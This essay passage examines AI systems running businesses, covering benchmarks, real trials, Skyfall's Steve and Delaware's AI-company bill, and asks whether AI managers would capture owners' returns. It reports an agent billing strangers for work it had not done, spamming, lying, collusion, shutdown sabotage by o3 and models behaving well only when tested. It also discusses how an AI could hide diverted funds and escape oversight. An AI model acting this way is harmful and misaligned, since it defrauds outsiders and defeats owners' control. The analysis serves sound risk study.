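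NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese games company, made a virtual executive named Tang Yu its rotating chief executive, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026). We can't tell from the title alone which decisions NetDragon's staff left to the software.

AI can still fall short even when a person sets the tasks. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the two models that score highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. But a model that does a research group's tasks badly might still run a shop well.

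### Simulated companies

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) put models in charge of a simulated software company. Each model started with $1 million and no customers, and ran the company for 500 simulated days or until it went bankrupt. It set prices, bought advertising, paid for research and negotiated with large customers. It could search the company's records, but it had to infer how satisfied customers were and how much they would pay from who cancelled and what people posted on a simulated social network. The score was the cash left at the end.

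The researchers ran sixteen models three times each, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Only three models finished any run with more than the $1 million they started with.

| Manager | Cash at the end of the best run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.4 million | 0 |
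| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 |
| Simple program without AI | $15.8 million | – |

The simple program kept its prices fixed, concentrated on a few groups of customers and bought computing capacity based on recent use. Its win is less impressive because the researchers tried many versions of it in the simulator and reported the best one. They estimated that the company could have ended with about $2.2 billion, but neither the program nor any of the models reached 1 per cent of that.

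The best runs also make the models look more dependable than they were. In three runs, GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million once and went bankrupt around day 190 twice, and a real owner would get only one attempt. In its successful run, it had no customers left by day 420. This did not hurt its score, which counted only cash, but a real owner would have had no business left to sell. Medieval lords had a similar problem with tenants near the end of a lease.

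Chen and colleagues also tried a version that lasted only 50 days, and no model they tested on it finished with more cash than it started with. Fifty days may be too short, since a new company has to spend on development and advertising before income arrives. The software around the model also affected the results. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse when they worked through their makers' coding tools than through the researchers' own basic set-up. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since this test, so its scores are somewhat out of date.

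Models do much better at running a simulated vending machine. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and manages a machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It must find suppliers, negotiate by email, restock the machine and pay a fee of $2 a day. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and unhappy customers demand refunds. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra ranked first with an average of $15,515 over five runs, about 31 times its starting money. Claude Opus 5 came second with $11,182. The best score had been rising by about $820 a month.

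Running a vending machine requires far fewer kinds of decisions than running a software company, which probably explains much of the difference. Chen and colleagues also object that a language model plays the suppliers in Vending-Bench, so an agent might win good terms with promises that no real supplier would believe. Andon Labs made the suppliers tougher in the second version, but they are still simulated.

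### Real shops and real money

In mid-2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic began Project Vend, in which a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, handling its stock, prices and orders. The shop lost money at first, partly through a discount scheme, according to IntuitionLabs. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) concluded that its agents were clearly not ready to manage businesses by themselves. They often put pleasing customers ahead of profit, and none had made a meaningful profit even though the company's staff regularly stepped in.

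A year later Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that the office machine had done so well after six months that it had become a bit boring. Petersson doubted that humans could do much better. Petersson has an interest in the project's success, so financial accounts would be stronger evidence. Still, the improvement is plausible, given how quickly scores rose in the simulation. An office shop is also an easy business in some ways, because it doesn't have to find its customers.

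Andon Labs then set models a harder task in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where they had to invent businesses and make a profit from strangers. Three models each started five real businesses, with $1,000 for each business. The other resources for each business included a bank account, a debit card and a way to take payments (Faisal 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The models could advertise but not send unsolicited messages, and people were not allowed to help them. The businesses opened on 30 November 2026 and ran for 77 hours.

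| Model | Sales | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

All fifteen businesses lost money, $2,742 in total, or 18 per cent of what Andon Labs had put in. Their twelve sales brought in $698, according to the Chinese news item *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (新智元, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything and spent only $65 per business on advertising. It had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, which Andon Labs attributed more to pessimism than to data.

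Few human founders who opened on a Monday would be in profit by Thursday, so the losses are weak evidence of how these businesses would have done in a year. The ranking is more informative because it shows that a manager who leaves the owner's money in the bank can place above one who finds customers when profit is the only measure. An owner who wants a business would have to set a target other than profit alone.

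Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a less tightly controlled test, which gave seven models $300 and a computer each, with instructions to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 had billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 had collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them unwanted messages. Muse had put itself to sleep for over 40 hours. Bottleneck Labs cancelled all the bills at once, but an ordinary owner who wasn't watching could have faced angry strangers and perhaps a fraud investigation.

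### Did Skyfall buy a company for its AI?

In July 2026 the San Francisco start-up Skyfall AI announced that it would buy a small online business for up to $1 million and let an AI run it. People would sign the purchase documents, set up the bank account and file the taxes. The AI would control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, and try to double revenue within six months.

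The plan has gone ahead, though with a larger role for people. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* that Skyfall had bought three small digital businesses by 9 November, and that a network of agents called Steve now runs them. A human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions.

The owner writes rules that software checks before Steve acts. A rule can allow an action, allow it and notify the owner, hold it for approval, or block it. For example, an owner could let Steve refund up to $30 without asking but hold larger refunds for approval. Fama and Jensen described this separation of proposing from approving. Arcedekne learned what his agents in Jamaica had done from letters that took weeks to arrive, while Steve's owner can stop a large refund before the customer receives it.

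Steve can also change its own code and instructions, within the owner's rules. During a website update, two of its agents kept passing the same job back and forth, and one of them lacked the access to do it. Steve then changed its setup so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes.

Monthly revenue at one of the three businesses rose by 127.7 per cent. At the second, it was still 3 per cent lower than when Skyfall bought the business, although Skyfall reports that revenue there had been falling for five years and has now stabilised. Steve had been running the third for only a week. These figures measure revenue, not profit, and come from Skyfall, which built Steve. Skyfall keeps the businesses anonymous, so outsiders can't easily check the figures. A new owner with money to spend might have improved a neglected business without any AI.

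Skyfall describes the businesses as running autonomously, but a person still makes some of the main decisions. Steve therefore has more authority than an AI that only carries out tasks, but less than the manager of a fully AI-run firm. Unlike most absentee owners, Skyfall designed its manager and is watching it closely. It has set aside another $2 million to buy five more start-ups, which it says Steve will run completely autonomously.

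### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

An AI can make a shop's decisions without legally being its manager. Delaware, where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered, is considering a bill that would let an AI agent hold that position. The bill would create a new type of business called the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) explains that an AIC directed by an AI agent could own and sell property, take on obligations, and sue or be sued in its own name.

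Each AIC would have a single owner, usually called a "member" in American limited liability companies, and the AI would manage the business without owning it. The member could be a person or a corporation. If it were a corporation, several companies might sit between the AIC and its nearest human owners, as in the railway pyramids of the 1920s.

An injured customer could sue the AIC, which would have to pay out of its own assets. If an AI had lost those assets through bad trading, the customer would recover little unless the law made someone else pay, such as the AIC's member or the AI's supplier. How the final law divides liability will therefore affect how closely members watch their AI managers. An owner who can lose only a small investment has less reason to supervise, as Adam Smith observed of shareholders.

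Delaware's bill would at first allow AICs only as tests under state supervision, known as a regulatory sandbox. It would also exempt many of the records these companies give regulators from the state's freedom of information law. That could protect trade secrets, but it would also keep journalists and other outsiders, on whom modern shareholders depend heavily, from learning how the companies behave.

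Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, set out the proposal in July 2026 with John Nay, the chief executive of an AI company called Norm Ai. Stan points out that Patibanda-Sanchez would run the scheme and that Nay founded the company building it. Nay and others had argued in a 2023 paper in *Science* that nothing in several states' laws clearly stops an AI from running a company already. If they are right, the bill would mainly provide certainty and supervision.

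On 26 October, James Comer, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor to request documents about the proposal, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). As of 19 November, nobody had introduced the draft bill in the state legislature.

### How do AI agents behave at work?

An owner would also want to know whether an AI's reports are reliable. Every week, Chen and colleagues asked each model to forecast the company's cash four weeks ahead. In the first four weeks, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were much more accurate than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in every run. The bad forecasts look like mistakes, since only the final cash counted towards the score and a false forecast would not have raised it. A manager in a real firm might gain from a rosy forecast,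 as Lionetto de' Rossi did from rosy accounts at the Medici's Lyons branch.

An owner would also worry about idleness. In Bottleneck Labs' test, almost every agent chose to sleep most of the time. A plantation overseer who did this would have been paid for nothing, but a sleeping agent costs little to run, so the owner mainly loses the sales it might have made. The test lasted only three days, and some of the agents may have been waiting for replies.

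Andon Labs' agents have also been susceptible to manipulation, according to ZenML. A customer who talks an AI into an unjustified discount takes income from the owner, even though the AI gains nothing. Andon Labs runs its businesses partly to find such weaknesses. A firm that mainly wanted to make money could limit the discounts its agent gives, as Steve's owner can limit refunds.

Companies monitor their agents, but the monitoring is imperfect.

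### Has an AI kept an owner's income?

An AI can lose an owner's money without keeping any of it. The cause may be an ordinary error, as when Skyfall's agents kept passing a website update back and forth, or poor judgement, as when Andon Labs' vending agents put pleasing customers ahead of profit.

Qwen's false bills are more troubling because the model was pursuing the goal it had been given. Bottleneck Labs had told it to make as much money as possible, and it tried to do so by billing strangers who owed nothing. Any money they paid would presumably have gone to the business. This kind of reward-seeking harms outsiders, though it could also harm the owner if they sue.

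To capture income as some Company servants did, an AI would have to divert the owner's money to its own use, for example by renting computers for its own purposes rather than for the business. None of the tests and businesses above provides a documented case of this. ZenML lists lying, collusion and power-seeking among the misbehaviour that Andon Labs has seen in its agents. Any of these should worry an owner, but none necessarily involves taking the owner's money, and collusion to keep prices high may even increase the owner's profit.

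There is no case so far of an AI manager diverting money, but that is weak evidence that AI managers are honest with it. These tests mostly measured profit, and some gave the model no reason to divert anything. In Vending-Bench 2, the model is told that its score depends solely on the year-end bank balance, so moving money elsewhere would only lower the score. The real businesses were small, most had run for a few days or months, and people were watching to see what the AI would do.

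Bottleneck Labs' experiment lost nearly $3,200, of which about $2,800 paid for running the AI models. The owner had agreed to this expense, so it was closer to a manager's salary than to theft. But the money went to the companies that supply the models, and it was due even though the businesses earned nothing.

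## Would AI managers capture their human owners' returns?

Nobody has yet documented an AI manager diverting an owner's money. The case for expecting it rests on reasoning about more capable systems and on a comparison with human managers. For the comparison to hold, six things would have to be true:

1. Owners hand over the main decisions, because firms that keep people in charge lose business.
2. The AI wants something other than the owner's return.
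3. The owner can't check most of what the AI does.
4. The owner can't cheaply replace it.
5. Courts and police can't or won't recover what it takes.
6. The AI, or somebody behind it, can hold on to the money.

Some human managers captured income without meeting every condition. For example, the courts had plenty of power over Irish middlemen but upheld their leases.

| Manager | What the manager wants | Can the owner check the work? | Can the owner replace the manager? | Who controls courts and force? | Can the manager own property? |
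|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish middleman | Profit rent | Little need, as the rent is fixed | Only when the lease ends | The state, which upholds the lease | Yes |
| East India Company servant | A fortune to take home | Rarely, and many months late | Yes, but often too late | In Bengal, largely the servants | Yes |
| Jamaican attorney | Commission and side profits | Crops more easily than costs | Yes, by letter | Colonists, some of them attorneys | Yes |
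| English reeve | Extra grain or money | Yes, every year | Yes | Mostly the lord | Yes, but the lord can recover losses from it |
| Modern chief executive | Pay, sometimes an easy life | Partly, through audited accounts | Yes, through the board or a takeover | The state | Yes |
| AI manager | Uncertain | Perhaps, but there may be too much to read | Yes, if another system can do the job | Human governments, for now | Not under present law |

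On these points an AI manager most resembles the reeve, who was unfree and faced auditors every autumn, though some reeves probably cheated anyway.

### Would owners hand over the decisions?

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues give detailed reasons to worry. They expect AI systems to become better and faster than people at choosing investments and suppliers. A firm that insisted on close human supervision would then lose business to one that let the AI decide. Each owner would give up a little more control for an ordinary commercial reason, without any AI having to plot against anyone.

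Dishonest managers are only a small part of their worry. Pay for labour makes up about 60 per cent of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. The economy mostly serves people because people work in it and spend what they earn. If AI did nearly all the work, people would need another source of income, such as government payments or the profits of firms they owned. Whether AI-run firms paid their owners would then matter far more than it does now.

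In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities. Accounts like this assume that progress in AI continues without interruption, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out, and that assumption has held up well so far.

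Owners will probably delegate, since absentee owners have always delegated when it was profitable. But a firm also becomes less competitive when its manager steals from it, and some checks hardly slow a business down. For example, a firm will lose few customers if its owner has to approve only the largest refunds.

### What would the manager want?

Most managers who captured owners' income wanted money for themselves or their families. An AI has no children or retirement to provide for. If it wants only what the owner wants, the owner has less to fear from it than from any attorney or Company servant.

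But developers can't reliably train an AI to want that. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the problem to writing a contract, which rarely covers everything that might happen. An AI told to make money may do something its owner would have forbidden, as Qwen did with its false bills.

An AI would capture its owner's income only if it wanted something the money could buy. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think almost any goal would lead an AI to want computing power, because it has to run on a computer to pursue the goal (Salib and Goldstein 2026, *AI Rights for Human Safety*). *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) cites recent evidence that AI agents acquire goals of their own, such as survival, and are willing to deceive people.

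The honesty condition gives an owner little protection here. A human manager who steals risks losing a good salary, but an AI has no salary to lose. The threat of being shut down may deter an AI that needs to keep running to reach its goal. But Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI that already expects its developer to shut it down or reprogram it has little more to lose from punishment, like a manager who is going home next year. The owner would therefore have to give the AI the right goals or stop a theft before it happened.

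### Does a cleverer manager take more?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has described a future in which AI systems pursue whatever is easy to measure, and the ones that seek influence gradually gain it. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this did not fit what economists know about agents. Economists use the term "agency rent" for the extra income an agent earns because others can't see everything the agent knows and does. Hanson finds it plausible that these rents grow roughly in line with the value of the work, so an AI that doubles its owner's returns might also double its own rent.

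Hanson adds that economists usually assume perfectly rational agents in their models and still find modest rents. He imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing someone to run the kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child does worse by choosing a cleverer person.

An example supports him. A mediocre steward gets £1,000 out of an estate and keeps £50, so the owner receives £950. A brilliant one gets £1,500 and keeps £300, so the owner receives £1,200. The brilliant steward keeps six times as much, but the owner is £250 better off. The Medici would have gained from cleverer managers too, because they lost far more through Portinari's bad loans than he kept.

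In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson concluded that the economics neither refutes Christiano's scenario nor provides much support for it. After a long search and conversations with specialists, they found only two papers in which the owner reasons less well than the agent. In most of the others, the owner also understands the situation perfectly, so Hanson's infinitely clever agents usually work for equally clever owners. The results also depend heavily on each model's assumptions, so they may not apply to AI.

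Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario didn't require unusually large rents. AI systems could accumulate ordinary rents and later use them to gain influence over the future. But a reader pointed out that an owner who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer may not have to give the agent any rent. Carlier and Davidson then changed their text from saying that AI agents would get some rents to saying that they could.

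In the comments on Carlier and Davidson's post, Hanson protested that he had never called the literature strong evidence against high rents. He had said only that anyone who thinks AI is radically different should have to show why. That is a fair demand of people who predict disaster. But economists have hardly studied owners who are much less capable than their managers, like Chaucer's lord, who thanked the reeve who was robbing him, so their silence on the subject isn't reassuring.

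### Checking and replacing an AI

Hanson's list of what makes agents hard to control is more useful than the general argument. Agents can keep more of the returns when they hide what they know and do, when results depend heavily on luck, when they are hard to replace, and when they can easily coordinate.

An AI is easy to copy, which should help the owner. If several suppliers offer equally good managers, none can demand much. An owner can also put a thousand copies of an AI in charge of simulated estates and offer each a different bribe, a test no landlord could have run on a land agent. Such tests are useful only if the AI behaves the same way when the money is real. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which models appeared to share their developers' goals only while being tested.

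Copies of one AI model may also be bad at checking one another. If an auditor has a 50 per cent chance of spotting a theft, three independent auditors will catch it 87.5 per cent of the time. Three copies with the same blind spot will catch it only 50 per cent of the time, or not at all if they are willing to cover for the manager.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could oversee AI labour at all, because there would be too much of it and it would be too fast and complex. But an owner who knows how much money came in and how much similar firms earn can limit what a manager takes without following each decision. A lord who could not watch every sheaf on his manor still had auditors who could compare the harvest with the seed. Such comparisons work less well in a new industry where nobody knows what a normal profit is.

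An AI manager might also resist being replaced. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model is now old, and interfering with a test script is much easier than stopping an owner from cancelling a subscription. Most owners would face a harder problem if the AI had reorganised the business so thoroughly that no one else could run it.

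### Who would enforce the owner's claim?

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, answered Hanson in *And the AI would have got away with it too if*. He thinks Hanson's argument depends entirely on institutions or rivals that can stop AI systems from abusing their position. Human agents betray their employers too when they can get away with it.

Carlier and Davidson agree that most of the economic models assume enforceable contracts, but add that people would notice if they couldn't enforce contracts with AI systems, and would stop using them. One reader doubted this, and the East India Company's history suggests that owners may indeed not pull out while a business still seems profitable. Its shareholders voted themselves larger dividends in 1766 and 1767, although its employees in Bengal had been ignoring orders for years.

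Another reader thought Armstrong was looking at the wrong kind of contract. An owner programs or instructs an AI, so no court has to make it comply. If that is right, the owner's protection depends less on the law and more on whether the training worked.

Some later writers expect owners of capital to do extremely well. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on Philip Trammell's blog, argues that workers now limit what capital can earn, because more hammers are of little use without more hands. Capital has received between 20 and 40 per cent of income in developed countries, but the essay predicts that once machines can do all the work, nearly all income will go to their owners. Even the founders of new companies will be AI systems with owners. Unless governments tax capital heavily, those who are richest at the changeover, and who save and invest best, will eventually own almost everything.

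The essay measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution. It could settle at around 0.95 after full automation if everyone paid the same tax rate, saved the same share, earned the same return and suffered no "wealth shocks".

An AI could keep its owner's returns, or a government could seize them. *Capital in the 22nd Century* explains how much owners could receive if their claims hold, but it isn't evidence that the claims will hold.

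Governments might protect owners less if they no longer needed their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have served their citizens partly because they relied on them for labour, taxes and soldiers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to them. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* predicts a similar loss of concern for ordinary people, but argues that AI would entrench those who already hold power. Large owners with influence over the government might then be quite safe, even though small shareholders would not be.

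An AI running a shop commands no troops, whereas the East India Company's servants in Bengal had an army. Carlier and Davidson suggest that guards who killed their kings may be a better comparison for some AI risks than ordinary employees. For most firms, then, the danger from force depends on who controls the army and police, which a shop owner can do very little about.

### Who would keep the money?

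Under present law an AI can't own property or make contracts that a court would enforce, so its owner could take anything it earned on the side. This makes it harder for an AI to keep income but doesn't rule it out. A chief executive can enjoy a company jet without owning it, and an AI could spend a firm's money on computing for its own purposes while the firm's accounts showed an ordinary business expense. It might also persuade or pay a person to hold assets for it, much as Robert Clive put his East India Company shares in other people's names.

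The company that supplies the AI may be a closer parallel to the middleman. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* points out that AI companies own their systems and therefore the systems' labour and what it produces. Timcke, in *The Enclosure of the Mind*, describes AI as a metered service that depends on privately owned infrastructure. A shop owner who rents an AI manager by the month has to pay whatever the supplier charges next month.

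Suppose an AI-run shop earns $100,000 a year before paying for its manager. Its supplier charges $20,000 for the AI manager, a second supplier offers an equally good one for $25,000, and a human manager would cost $70,000. The first supplier can raise its price to $25,000 before it loses the customer. If the second went out of business, the first could charge up to $70,000, and the owner's income would fall from $75,000 to $30,000. The supplier would receive the extra $45,000 without anyone breaking the law, and the AI would keep none of it.

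The shop's owner would then be more like the middleman's undertenants, whose rents could rise every few years, than like the Irish landlord. A long contract at a fixed price would protect the owner from the supplier, just as a long lease protected the middleman from the landlord.

The supplier's gain would go to its shareholders, who are mostly people or funds that invest for people. This would be a serious problem for the owners of other firms, but people as a whole would not lose the money.

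### Losing ground slowly

A manager can become rich by taking a little each year. An owner who reinvests everything at 5 per cent has $11.47 after 50 years for every dollar at the start. If the manager keeps a fifth of the return each year, the owner earns 4 per cent and ends up with $7.11, which is 38 per cent less. If the manager invests what it keeps at 5 per cent, it ends up with the missing 38 per cent. Faster growth makes the owner richer, but it also makes the manager's share of the total wealth grow faster.

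| Return before the manager's fifth | Return to the owner | $1 after 50 years without capture | $1 after 50 years with capture | Owner's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | $11.47 | $7.11 | 38% |
| 10% | 8% | $117 | $47 | 60% |
| 20% | 16% | $9,100 | $1,671 | 82% |

The bottom row shows why people can disagree about whether such an outcome is bad. The owner has lost most of what the investment could have earned but is still 1,671 times richer than at the start. But if land and energy have become 2,000 times more expensive, the owner can buy less of them than before.

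Beren Millidge makes a similar argument about humanity as a whole in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024). Before the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocrats held most of the capital and ran most governments. Within 100 to 200 years they became minor figures, in many countries without violence. The new wealth was in factories and railways, and much of it went to people who started with little. Millidge expects AI to create new kinds of capital too, and thinks human owners would struggle to buy into all of them.

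An index fund would not solve this, because it can't buy start-ups that are still private. *Capital in the 22nd Century* gives this some support. Private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now. But the paper expects large private investors to get the gains that small savers miss, while Millidge expects much of the gain to go to AI systems.

The aristocrats' decline is a weak parallel for managers capturing their owners' returns. A duke who failed to buy railway shares missed a profit, but his steward didn't take it. The industrialists who overtook him could also own their factories, while an AI can't own one at present.

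Millidge also argues that owners are bound to fall behind unless they capture all the new value, because losing even 1 per cent of it to AI systems in each round of growth keeps shrinking their share. This is true only if owners never recover any of what they lose. Suppose people lose 1 per cent of their holdings to AI systems in each round but recover 4 per cent of what the systems hold, through taxes or trade. The human share then falls only until it reaches 80 per cent, when people recover as much as they lose. A government that could still tax AI-held wealth could therefore stop the decline.

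Millidge's point about managers is stronger. Investors already have little control over the companies they own. AI managers would also think and act faster than their owners, who could lose effective control long before they lost legal ownership. Millidge still expects people to live better than they do now for a long time, and thinks the whole process could take decades or centuries.

In an older argument, human owners lose their returns without anyone taking them. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) starts from the premise that firms grow mainly by reinvesting their profits, so anything a firm pays out to households slows its growth. In a market with very advanced AI and hardly any political limits, firms that paid their owners would probably lose to firms that had no real owners or belonged only to other firms.

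A firm that earns 5 per cent a year and pays out 2 per cent grows at 3 per cent. After 50 years, a rival that started at the same size and reinvested the full 5 per cent would be about 2.6 times as large. But paying no dividend doesn't in itself hurt the owners, who can sell some of their shares when they want money. Pueyo's argument therefore depends on firms that no human ultimately owns. Either someone would have to fund such firms without expecting anything back, or existing firms would have to set them up or buy one another until no outside shareholders were left. A law requiring every firm to have an identifiable human owner would make this much harder.

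### Should AI systems have property of their own?

Salib and Goldstein propose that the law let sufficiently capable AI systems own property, make contracts and sue over harm. This seems at first to threaten owners. The proposal's main aim is to prevent a violent conflict between people and AI, not to protect shareholders.

The argument begins with a simple game between people and an AI. If they leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and its unprepared opponent gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack. A treaty would not help, because no court would be left to enforce it after one side had won.

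Contracts for small exchanges are easier to enforce. An AI might develop a vaccine in return for computing time, with each side gaining 3. After 1,667 such exchanges, each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking. Both sides then do better by keeping the peace, provided each expects the other to keep trading.

The sum of 5,000 doesn't account for impatience. If each side values next year's gains at nine-tenths of this year's, one exchange a year forever is worth 30 today. For trade to be worth more than 5,000, there would have to be at least 167 exchanges a year. That is plausible, because Salib and Goldstein expect billions of agreements. But the peace would depend on a lot of trade happening soon, and an impatient AI might not wait for it.

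The proposal would also change the honesty condition. An AI that earned and kept an income would have something to lose if its owner caught it stealing. The owner would openly give the AI part of the return, much as Cornwallis paid his officials in Bengal. But a bank account would also make it far easier for a dishonest AI to keep what it took.

Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI could use its wealth to become dangerous, so they would grant it rights only on the condition that it not use its assets to increase its ability to harm people. They also think trade could continue after AI systems became better than people at everything, because the AI would still gain by leaving less valuable tasks to people. A reader of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a post about the proposal, asked whether such systems would soon own everything. One of the authors replied that much depends on whether people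 keep this comparative advantage.

Windfall Trust's post argues for the same rights on economic grounds. If AI systems can keep some of what they earn, they have a reason to work harder and invent more. AI companies could take a share of these earnings, and governments could tax and redistribute large fortunes. Even if AI systems consumed half of everything, people would be better off once the economy was more than twice the size it would otherwise have been.

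If AI rights raised growth from 3 to 5 per cent a year and AI systems took half of all income, it would take about 36 years for people's income to reach what it would have been without the change. But some of the post's historical evidence is about one-off gains, such as a finding that abolishing serfdom raised Russia's GDP by nearly 18 per cent. If AI rights had a one-off effect of that size and AI systems took the same share, people would be left with 59 per cent of what they would have had otherwise. People would come out ahead only if AI rights raised the growth rate itself for a long time.

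Arbel and colleagues propose a compromise called the A-corp, a company that identifiable people own and AI systems run. It would hold property in its own name and act only through a secure digital certificate, which the owner would give to a senior AI manager. That manager could then give other AI systems limited permissions. Arbel and colleagues recognise that an AI with too much authority could take the company's assets, but they expect senior managers to guard against this and badly run A-corps to go out of business.

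This would help the senior manager control junior AI systems more than it would help the owner control the senior manager. Arbel and colleagues themselves expect an A-corp's goals to match those of its senior AI managers. The owner would still need a way to take back the certificate and find out where the money had gone.

### Are the historical cases a fair sample?

Historians have more to write about when a manager steals. Suppose 10 of 100 managers were thieves, and historians wrote about 8 of the thieves and 9 of the honest ones. Thieves would make up nearly half of the recorded cases, though only one in ten managers stole. Hanson appeals to the broad study of agents instead of a few striking stories, which addresses part of this problem.

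Some less selective records, such as Smith and Forster's crop figures for ordinary sugar estates and the long run of American share returns, suggest that most delegation works tolerably well. But managers who stole without being caught don't appear as thieves in any record, so the evidence could be biased in either direction.

Even a perfect sample of past managers would be an uncertain guide to AI, because it would show how often managers with human motives cheated under human law. AI managers might also fail together. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a one-in-ten chance of hiring a manager who takes everything. An investor who owns a little of each firm will lose about a tenth of the money if the managers are different people. If all 1,000 firms use the same AI model and its copies behave alike, the investor will probably lose nothing but has a one-in-ten chance of losing everything. One attorney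 managed fifteen estates on St Vincent in 1854, which is a very small precedent for this shared risk.
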